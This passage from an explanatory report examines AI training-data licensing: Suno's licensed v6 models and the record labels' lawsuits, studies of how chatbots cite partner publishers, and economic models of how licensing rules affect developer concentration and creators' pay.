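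Before September, neither of Suno's paid plans limited downloads, according to Music Business Worldwide. A Premier subscriber's 10,000 monthly credits were enough for about 2,000 songs. If that allowance is unchanged, a subscriber who uses all of it can now download about 3 percent of the songs. Suno says the limits make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". The labels have the same worry. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), their latest complaint cites a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026.

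| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Major labels with a deal | Universal, Warner | Warner |
| Major labels still suing | Sony | Universal, Sony |
| Downloads | None | 20 or 60 a month on paid plans |
| Licensed model | Still to come in September 2026 | v6, launched 9 September 2026 |
| Recordings in the newest label suit | 30,117 | 60,202 |

The difference between Suno and Udio also suggests that the limits come from contracts. Both have a deal with Warner, but only Udio has one with Universal, and only Udio bans all downloads. Suno's chief music officer argued in February for "open studios, not walled gardens", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026).

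### What Suno's new models learned from

Suno's v6 generation has three models. Paying subscribers can use the flagship, v6, and v6-wild, which gives less predictable results, while v6-mini is open to everyone. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" and used no music from Universal or Sony. He said the new data combined music licensed from Suno's partners with data from its users.

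The partners are Warner, the music company BMG, and Believe, which distributes independent artists and owns TuneCore, another distributor. Not all of their music was in the models at launch. Suno said it had begun to add BMG's, and Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) describes music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists as only now being added. The first version of v6 may therefore have learned mostly from Warner's catalogue, and from whichever part of it Warner supplied, since Brody said the label had worked out "which music to hand over".

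Suno has not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Brody also declined to give Bonifacic specifics about the training data (Bonifacic, 2026, *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). Without those amounts, nobody outside the companies can use the selective-clearance formula to calculate how far the mix of genres, decades or languages has moved.

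Universal and Sony dispute that v6 is a clean replacement. They sued again on 18 September 2026, arguing that Suno built v6 by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce the behaviour of an older one. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reports that the labels rely partly on a podcast interview in which Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said v6 drew on the outputs of earlier versions. The labels argue that the value of the copied recordings passed into the old models, then into the songs those models made, and then into v6. Damages could reach $9 billion, at the legal maximum of $150,000 for each of 60,202 recordings.

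How much information could have passed this way depends on what Suno means by user data. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it means preferences. It generates two versions of every song and records which one the user seems to like better. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, while a three-minute song in an ordinary compressed file takes up about 23 million bits. By that crude measure, a hundred million choices carry less information than five songs. Preferences can teach a model what listeners enjoy, but very little about how a particular recording sounds.

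Training on songs the old models generated would be very different. Suno's statement rules out training on audio that users uploaded, but it does not rule out training on audio that Suno's own models generated. Its terms of service would allow that, because they let the company improve its models with anything users submit or generate. The dispute resembles the one over rewritten web pages, where a developer also trains on text whose source it never cleared. If Suno has to produce v6's training records, they should show whether it trained on the old models' songs. The labels' claim remains an allegation. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it decides the fair-use question in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

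### Whether the licensed songs are better or more varied

Suno said in August that its new models beat everything it had released "on every metric we've ever measured", but it did not name the metrics or publish scores. Brody attributed the improvement mainly to research and to tuning on users' preferences, and said that much of what makes a model better is not its data. That is plausible. If so, a higher score for v6 would not show that losing Universal's and Sony's recordings did no harm, because a model with the same improvements and the old data might have scored even higher.

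Suno has also made outside testing harder by retiring its old models, because nobody can now give the same request to both generations. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* warns that users who extend or remix an old song will do so on the new models, and that the result may sound different. But the old songs remain playable, so a researcher could collect songs from before September along with the requests that produced them, run those requests through v6, and ask listeners to compare the pairs without knowing which model made each song.

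Variety has to be measured separately. A researcher could repeat the same request many times and count the distinct styles, tempos or instruments in the resulting songs. Suno designed v6 and v6-wild to differ in variety, so they would probably get different scores, and a narrow range in the flagship could reflect a preference for polished results rather than a gap in its data. A stronger sign of missing data would be a weakness that all three models share only in styles where Universal and Sony own most of the recordings.

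### What artists can choose

The choices Suno's agreements give artists depend on the company. Believe's and TuneCore's artists can decide whether Suno adds their music to its models. Warner chose the music it supplied, and Suno has announced that Warner's artists can decide whether users may make new songs with their names, voices and likenesses. In *Introducing v6*, Shulman (2026) describes such artist-by-artist products as still in development. For now, Suno blocks requests to imitate a known artist or song, according to Axios.

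When a user can't get a song in a famous singer's voice, the block may therefore be the reason, whether or not v6 was trained on the singer's recordings. Suno may lift the block for some artists when the opt-in products arrive, without retraining anything. Universal is taking a similar approach with the audio company ElevenLabs on a planned service that will let fans remix songs by participating artists. The service was still in development when ElevenLabs (2026) announced it in September.

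### Whether chatbots favour publishers with deals

Chatbots that search the web show their sources, so outsiders can count how often they cite licensed publishers and check whether the citations are right. In November 2024 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT's search tool 200 quotations from 20 publications and asked where each came from. Some of the publishers had deals with OpenAI, and others had none or were suing it. ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong 153 times, and only seven answers indicated that it couldn't find the source.

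The Tow Center repeated the exercise with eight chatbots in March 2025, using one passage from each of 200 articles, for 1,600 queries in all. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for xAI's Grok 3. A deal did not guarantee accuracy, even for a partner's own articles. Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten passages and gave no link to it.

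Ten passages are too few to show that the deal made no difference. ChatGPT was wrong on 134 of 200 queries, or 67 percent. At that rate, it would get one or none of a publisher's ten passages right about one time in nine by chance. The study is good evidence that chatbots often cited licensed publishers badly in early 2025, but weak evidence about whether they cited them better than unlicensed ones. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the error rates no longer describe current chatbots.

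Publishers also sometimes appeared in answers without having given permission. Perplexity's paid version correctly identified nearly a third of 90 passages from articles that its crawler was not supposed to reach. It may have found reprints or quotations on other sites. If so, an unlicensed newspaper would appear in answers about as much as a licensed one.

The better evidence on how often chatbots cite partner publishers comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. For a report published in early 2026, it put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and analysed more than 2,500 links. The *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in nearly six out of ten ChatGPT answers. The *Financial Times*, another partner, also appeared often. The *Telegraph*, the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and GB News rarely appeared, and ChatGPT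 did not cite the BBC at all.

Licensing deals are only one possible explanation for which news sources ChatGPT cites. The *Guardian* is free to read, and the BBC and the *Daily Mail* both block AI crawlers, so ChatGPT would probably have cited the *Guardian* more often than either even without a contract. The *Financial Times* is stronger evidence that deals matter, because most of its articles are behind a paywall and a licence is the obvious way for a chatbot to reach them. But GB News allows AI crawlers and is still rarely cited, so access alone isn't enough to get a source cited. ChatGPT may be choosing sources by reputation, or by how well their articles match the question.

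The effect of a deal is easier to isolate when the deal starts on a known date. For example, Anthropic's agreement with the Associated Press became public in November 2026. Researchers who had asked Claude the same questions every week since the summer could check whether its citations of the agency jumped that month, and whether citations also rose in chatbots from companies with no new deals. If only Claude's rose, the deal would be the most likely cause. The result would still be evidence about Claude's search tool, not its training.

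## What economic models say about concentration and pay

Rules that make developers pay for training data also affect how many developers can compete. A flat fee is a fixed cost that stays the same however much a company earns, so companies with more revenue spend a smaller share of it on the fee.

Suppose a developer needs a bundle of licences that costs $1 billion a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the bundle would cost about 1.5 percent of that. The same bundle would cost twenty times the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million a year. A 2 percent royalty on revenue would instead cost Anthropic $1.36 billion a year and the start-up $1 million. The flat fee is cheaper than the royalty for any developer with annual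 revenue above $50 billion.

Sellers can charge different developers different prices. Perplexity and ProRata already offer publishers a share of revenue, and a publisher loses little by accepting a small payment from a small company unless its big customers then demand the same terms. The cost of making a deal is harder to reduce for small buyers. Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, argues in an essay for ProMarket that negotiating, auditing and integrating large content agreements takes specialised staff whom small developers can't afford. He also worries that a long exclusive contract could keep other developers from using an archive that has no substitute. Some large owners do sell to several developers, though, including News Corp, which has deals with both OpenAI and Meta.

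Peukert expects both sides of the market to concentrate, because only the largest publishers can bargain directly and only the largest developers can pay them. Developers without licensed archives then train on older and narrower data, so their models get worse and some developers leave the market. With fewer developers bidding, the price of content falls.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that models get noticeably worse without the licensed archives. When Fan and colleagues removed more than a thousand news sites from an English training corpus, their small models scored about the same on general tests. The claim is more convincing for Norwegian-language models, or for products that must answer questions about this week's news.

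### Whether developers could license enough text

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, published in a ProMarket symposium in November 2025, Matthew Sag (2025) argues that even a rich developer couldn't license enough text to train a leading model. One work adds almost nothing to a corpus of trillions of tokens, so a contract is worth the trouble only when the seller holds clear rights to a large collection. Few sellers do, and even those few own too little text. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.

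That is about 47 million tokens a year. A hundred newspapers of that size, each with 50 years of archives, would supply 1.6 percent of Llama 3's training text. Openly licensed text is also too scarce, since the four main parts of Common Corpus hold about an eighth as much text as Llama 3 used. Sag concludes that developers can't train a leading model on licensed and public-domain text alone, but adds that this doesn't settle whether unlicensed training is fair use.

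His calculation is strong evidence against requiring a separate deal for every work, but weaker evidence against licensing some works. A developer that could lawfully use the open web would need contracts only for what the web lacks, such as paywalled journals.

Michael Weinberg, who questioned whether developers can trust Wikimedia's licence labels, objects to the licensing deals that companies have already signed. He argues that a large media company owns only a small part of what a model needs, but its public influence and lawyers let it charge far more than its works contribute. He expects such companies to take most of the licensing money before anyone else can negotiate, much as big record labels do on Spotify. He also expects the deals to weaken the fair-use defence of developers who can't pay.

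Weinberg wrote this in August 2024. The Ross ruling two years later partly confirmed his fear about fair use. His claim about money is weaker because it assumes a fixed licensing budget. A developer that pays News Corp to avoid a lawsuit still has reason to fear one from novelists, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement went to the owners of books, most of whom had no deal with the company.

### What else keeps small developers out

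Computing costs already exclude most companies from the top of the market. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, cites 2024 estimates for several large models. Hardware made up 47 to 65 percent of development costs, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The estimates did not list data separately. Peukert estimates that data deals up to September 2025 were worth at least $300 million. The true figure is higher, since News Corp's deal with OpenAI and Reddit's contracts total about $450 million, but those contracts run for several years.

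At today's prices, licences are a minor barrier. That could change if the law required permission for everything. The same 2024 estimates suggest the most expensive training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a licence bundle costing $1 billion a year would double the bill for a developer of that size. It would hurt smaller projects far more. A university group can train a modest model for a few hundred thousand dollars, and it could not save enough on computing to offset a large flat fee.

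Companies can also compete by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a general one from scratch. Peukert cites a study in which most of 310 models fine-tuned for particular tasks beat GPT-4 on a wide range of those tasks. These companies don't need to license a whole pretraining corpus, but they depend on someone else to build the model they start from.

Free use also favours large companies. Even if anyone may train on any text they can lawfully reach, a company with its own platform still has posts that its rivals can't reach. A copyright exception removes the legal barrier but doesn't require platforms to give rivals access, and neither would a compulsory licence unless it included a right of access.

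The evidence on how copyright rules affect entry comes from comparing countries. Peukert reports that research output, patents and the founding of new ventures grow about 0.5 percent faster in countries whose copyright law allows text and data mining or has similar exceptions. The comparison controls for wealth, population and research spending, but countries with such exceptions may also differ in unmeasured ways. It also covers all new ventures, not just AI developers.

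### Licences open to every developer

A collective licence could remove much of the fixed cost, because a start-up would sign the same contract as Google. Collecting societies such as the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and VG WORT in Germany sell these licences, and already offer them for some uses of AI. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026), published by the Copyright Clearance Center, describes the typical customer as a business whose employees copy articles for their work, including when they prompt an AI system. Prompting with an article is a far smaller use than training a model on millions of them.

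A voluntary licence covers only the owners who join. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, examines a Nordic solution, in which the law lets a body representing many owners of one kind of work license non-members' works too. Non-members can usually opt out. In his ProMarket essay, Peukert goes further, proposing a statutory licence that owners couldn't refuse. A public authority or collecting body would sell it for all copyrighted web material, and a tribunal would regularly review the fee. Peukert has a small, disclosed interest in the outcome because VG WORT and the music society GEMA represent him as a rights holder.

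The European Parliament made a milder request in its resolution of 10 March 2026, urging the Commission to help owners form voluntary collective licences, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). The resolution also called for courts to presume infringement when an AI company doesn't disclose its training data, unless the company proves otherwise.

Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025), in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI*, argue for collective licensing. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, is sceptical of the idea, which she discussed in a UCLA Law Review article on fair use and again in a 2026 paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One of her objections, according to Stephens in the pro-licensing blog *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, is that generative AI uses every form of content. Collecting societies grew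 up around particular trades, such as songwriting or book publishing, so a developer would need licences from dozens of them, and nobody represents the people who write forum posts.

Because nobody can trace which training documents shaped an answer, Sag thinks a music-style collecting society for training would work like a tax and pay mainly the large owners who already have deals. A statutory scheme could avoid tracing by paying on some other measure, such as the number of words in the corpus. But that would reward volume, and people could collect royalties by publishing machine-written filler.

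The payments would also be small. If Anthropic paid a 2 percent royalty and the collecting body divided it equally over a corpus of ten trillion words, an 80,000-word novel would earn about $11 a year. A blog with 20,000 words would earn less than $3, which might not cover the cost of finding the blogger. Meta has used this point against licensing, telling the US Copyright Office that any fair royalty would be "incredibly small" (quoted in Copyright Alliance's *Generative AI Licensing Isn’t Just Possible, It’s Essential*). But small royalties can't make licensing unaffordable. The cost comes from finding millions of owners, and a statutory licence moves that job from each developer to one central body.

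### What a statutory licence would pay

Four recent economic models of these rules either include a single AI company or fix the degree of competition in advance, so they can predict who gets paid but not how many developers would survive. The argument that licensing reduces the number of developers therefore still relies mostly on simple calculations about fixed costs.

Peukert's analysis for the European Parliament compares the four main rules. The value of AI to its users is

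A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

where D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of it that developers may use. If γ is above one, leaving out part of the stock does more than proportional damage, because what remains is less representative. The term μ compares the flow of new works with the flow needed to replace works that have gone stale, and equals one when replacement is complete. The exponent m sets how much freshness matters. Royalties raise the price of AI but also pay creators to make new works, which brings μ closer to one.

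With parameters taken partly from published studies, the model gives these results in billions of dollars a year. The figures for users and AI companies are combined.

| Rule | Users and AI companies | Creators, after the cost of extra works | Administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 99.0 | 0.003 | −0.2 | 98.8 |
| Opt-in market, equal bargaining power | 56.2 | 32.2 | −3.8 | 84.6 |
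| Free use | 79.8 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Free use with opt-out | 73.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Opt-in market, best terms for creators | 25.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 | 63.6 |

In Peukert's model, the statutory licence gives the best overall outcome but barely raises creators' net income. Creators receive about $2.2 billion in royalties and spend nearly all of it making extra works, which leaves them $3 million better off. Peukert sets the royalty at that level because a higher one would raise prices for users without making AI more useful. Creators do far better in a licensing market, but users are worse off. People who accept the model could therefore still support different laws, depending on how much weight they give to creators' income.

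The ranking depends on how much creators cut back when AI companies use their work without payment. Peukert cites three studies of stock-photo platforms that found that contributions fell by about a fifth after AI-related changes. Photographers who sell stock images may react more strongly than bloggers or scientists, who often write for reasons other than money. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*, a 2026 article on models trained on scientific papers, points out that researchers seldom earn money directly from their publications. Royalties for their papers would go mostly to publishers.

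Fagan (2026) warns that AI summaries also threaten new work by keeping readers from the sites that pay for it. The evidence is mixed. Peukert cites an early study in which overall traffic to American news sites held steady after Google introduced its summaries, but a 2026 field experiment found that the summaries diverted readers from publishers.

The dollar figures are also dated. They appear to follow a 2025 estimate that AI was worth $97 billion a year to American users while the industry earned $7 billion. Anthropic alone now earns more than $14 billion a quarter. Peukert calls the figures illustrations rather than policy advice. He also finds that setting the royalty slightly too low does more damage than setting it slightly too high, because a low rate leaves new works unfunded.

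### Compensation after the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes that owners and developers can't negotiate before training at all. In Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, many creators each sell a work to their own group of customers, and one AI company sells a general product. Training on the works makes the AI cheaper to improve, but the AI sometimes reproduces a work, so a customer who already has the AI may not need to buy the original. If ρ is the chance that this happens and x is the quality of the work, the creator's best price brings in

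revenue = ¼ × (1 − ρ) × x

A 20 percent chance of reproduction therefore cuts the creator's revenue by 20 percent. The creator responds by investing less in quality. If producing a work of quality x costs x²/2, quality also falls by 20 percent.

Full copyright prevents this loss but also keeps the works out of training. Gans finds that society is better off without copyright protection when the works improve AI a great deal compared with the harm done to them, and with full protection when the harm is large. An early draft of the paper also covered small models, whose makers can negotiate with owners, and for these Gans found copyright protection better than none.

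Gans prefers a third rule, which works like fair use with damages. The developer trains on everything, and creators can then sue for lost profits if their losses exceed a threshold. This gives creators more reason to invest than they would have without copyright, and the developer gets more training data than it would under full copyright. Gans kept this conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2026.

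In Gans's model, everyone learns how much each creator has lost. Real plaintiffs, such as the writers who sued Meta, have struggled to prove their losses, and a small creator may lose less than a lawsuit costs. The rule could also favour large developers, because a start-up that trains freely could later be bankrupted by a bill it couldn't predict. The model can't capture this advantage because it has only one AI company, though Gans partly accounts for the risk of bankruptcy by letting the threshold for damages fall only as far as the developer can afford.

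Yang and Zhang (2024) study the same conflict over time. According to Gans's summary, their model covers creators and AI companies over repeated rounds, and includes both rules on training and rules on whether AI output can be copyrighted. Both sets of rules affect how many people keep creating, and therefore what later AI models can be trained on.

### When payment costs creators their customers

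Paying creators can also change how a platform treats their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace like Shutterstock, which sells contributors' pictures and also offers an image generator trained on them. It has two creators, one better than the other, and customers whose tastes lie somewhere between the two styles. The generator can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for the creators' works and another for AI images, and it pays each creator a share of her own sales. A creator who can't cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her.

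When the platform doesn't pay for training, it needs the weaker creator to sell enough to stay, so it holds down the price of human work. When it must share AI revenue, she can stay without selling anything, so the platform raises the price of human work and steers customers to the generator. The table applies the model's formulas to the paper's illustrative values, per 1,000 customers and in arbitrary units of money.

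| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, creators share AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the generator | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker creator's income | 10 | 5 | 76 |
| Stronger creator's income | 35 | 37 | 90 |
| Platform's profit | 106 | 429 | 389 |
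| Customers' gain (value minus price) | 98 | 62 | 3 |

The generator is equally good and equally expensive in the last two columns. Payment for training moves 323 more customers to it, and both creators earn much more than before. Customers lose almost all of their gain, because the platform charges them the most they will pay for an AI image and raises the price of the alternative. The total gain to everyone still rises slightly. In this example the platform would rather not share its AI revenue, so creators would need a law to get a share.

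The result depends on each creator being important. The model has only two creators, so losing one badly damages the generator, and that threat protects the weaker creator's sales when she isn't paid for training. A real library has hundreds of thousands of contributors, and no platform would lower its prices to keep one of them. Without payment, such a contributor could lose her customers and get nothing, so payment looks better than it does in the model. Luo and colleagues also note that the threat weakens if the platform is allowed to keep using works after their creator has left.

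The result holds when the generator takes moderate effort to use, but the weaker creator regains some customers if the effort is high enough. It also holds when AI revenue is divided by contribution instead of equally, if both creators' works are equally useful for training. If the weaker creator's works are much less useful, her share may not cover her costs. The model treats the quality of the works as fixed, so it can't show whether someone who earns money only from training data would keep making good pictures.

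This result differs from Peukert's mainly because the two models allow different things to change. In Peukert's model, royalties bring in new works and improve the AI, so users can end up better off. In Luo and colleagues' model, the AI is equally good either way, so users only face higher prices. Which model fits better depends on whether paying contributors leads them to produce more work. The stock-photo studies measured only how contributors reacted to AI, not how they would react to being paid.

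### One buyer and many sellers

If licensing does drive small developers out, those that remain can pay less for content. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case of a single AI company buying from many creators. In the model, each creator's work is an imperfect guide to the right answer to a user's question. More effort makes the work more accurate, and some creators' work reflects a shared trend or bias. The company combines the works and earns more when its answers are more accurate.

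Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds one unit of value to the AI, and h units cost her h²/2. Society does best at h = 1, where one more unit would cost as much as it adds. To get h units, the company has to offer a price of h per unit, or h² in total. Its profit is h − h², which is highest at h = ½. The company therefore buys half the effort that would be best for society, because buying more would raise the price of every unit.

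Creators who follow the crowd lose proportionally less because their works overlap, so society needs little extra effort from each of them. In a market full of such creators, each supplies about 79 percent of the ideal amount. Dai and colleagues call original creators' larger proportional loss an "originality penalty". The company's buying power holds original creators further below the ideal, but this doesn't mean that it pays them a lower price per unit, and they can still earn more than the others.

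The paper then considers what happens over time. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their works become more alike. Extra copies of similar work are worth little, so the price falls, and original creators with better options may leave. If they all do, the AI's accuracy reaches a limit, however much ordinary work the company buys. This result depends on the company paying everyone the same price because it can't tell original work from imitation. If it could, it would keep paying the original creators, and they would stay.

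Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators. The deal sets the per-unit price at the efficient level and adds a lump sum paid by one side to the other. In the example above, a price of 1 per unit would lead the creator to put in the ideal effort but leave the company with no profit, so the company wouldn't sign. If the creator gives back a lump sum of 0.25, she keeps 0.25 after her costs, twice the 0.125 she would make bargaining alone. The company also makes 0.25, the same as before. The extra gain comes from effort that the company had been discouraging.

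Ordinary collecting societies mainly save their members the cost of negotiating. This one would also have to match the buyer's power and reward originality, which would require knowing how original each creator is, what her effort costs and what she could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues assume the society knows all this and call the design a benchmark rather than a finished policy. In practice, creators would have reason to exaggerate their originality.

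The model assumes a single buyer, which makes the problem look worse than it is now, since OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others all buy content. Competition between them should push prices up. The model also leaves out creators' ordinary customers, which is why nobody in it makes any effort when training is free. Novelists also sell to readers, and those sales help a rate-setter judge what a novel is worth. If AI companies become the main buyers of some kinds of writing, rate-setters would lose that guide to a fair price. A body that bargained for all creators would probably need an exemption from competition law, as some American licensing schemes have.
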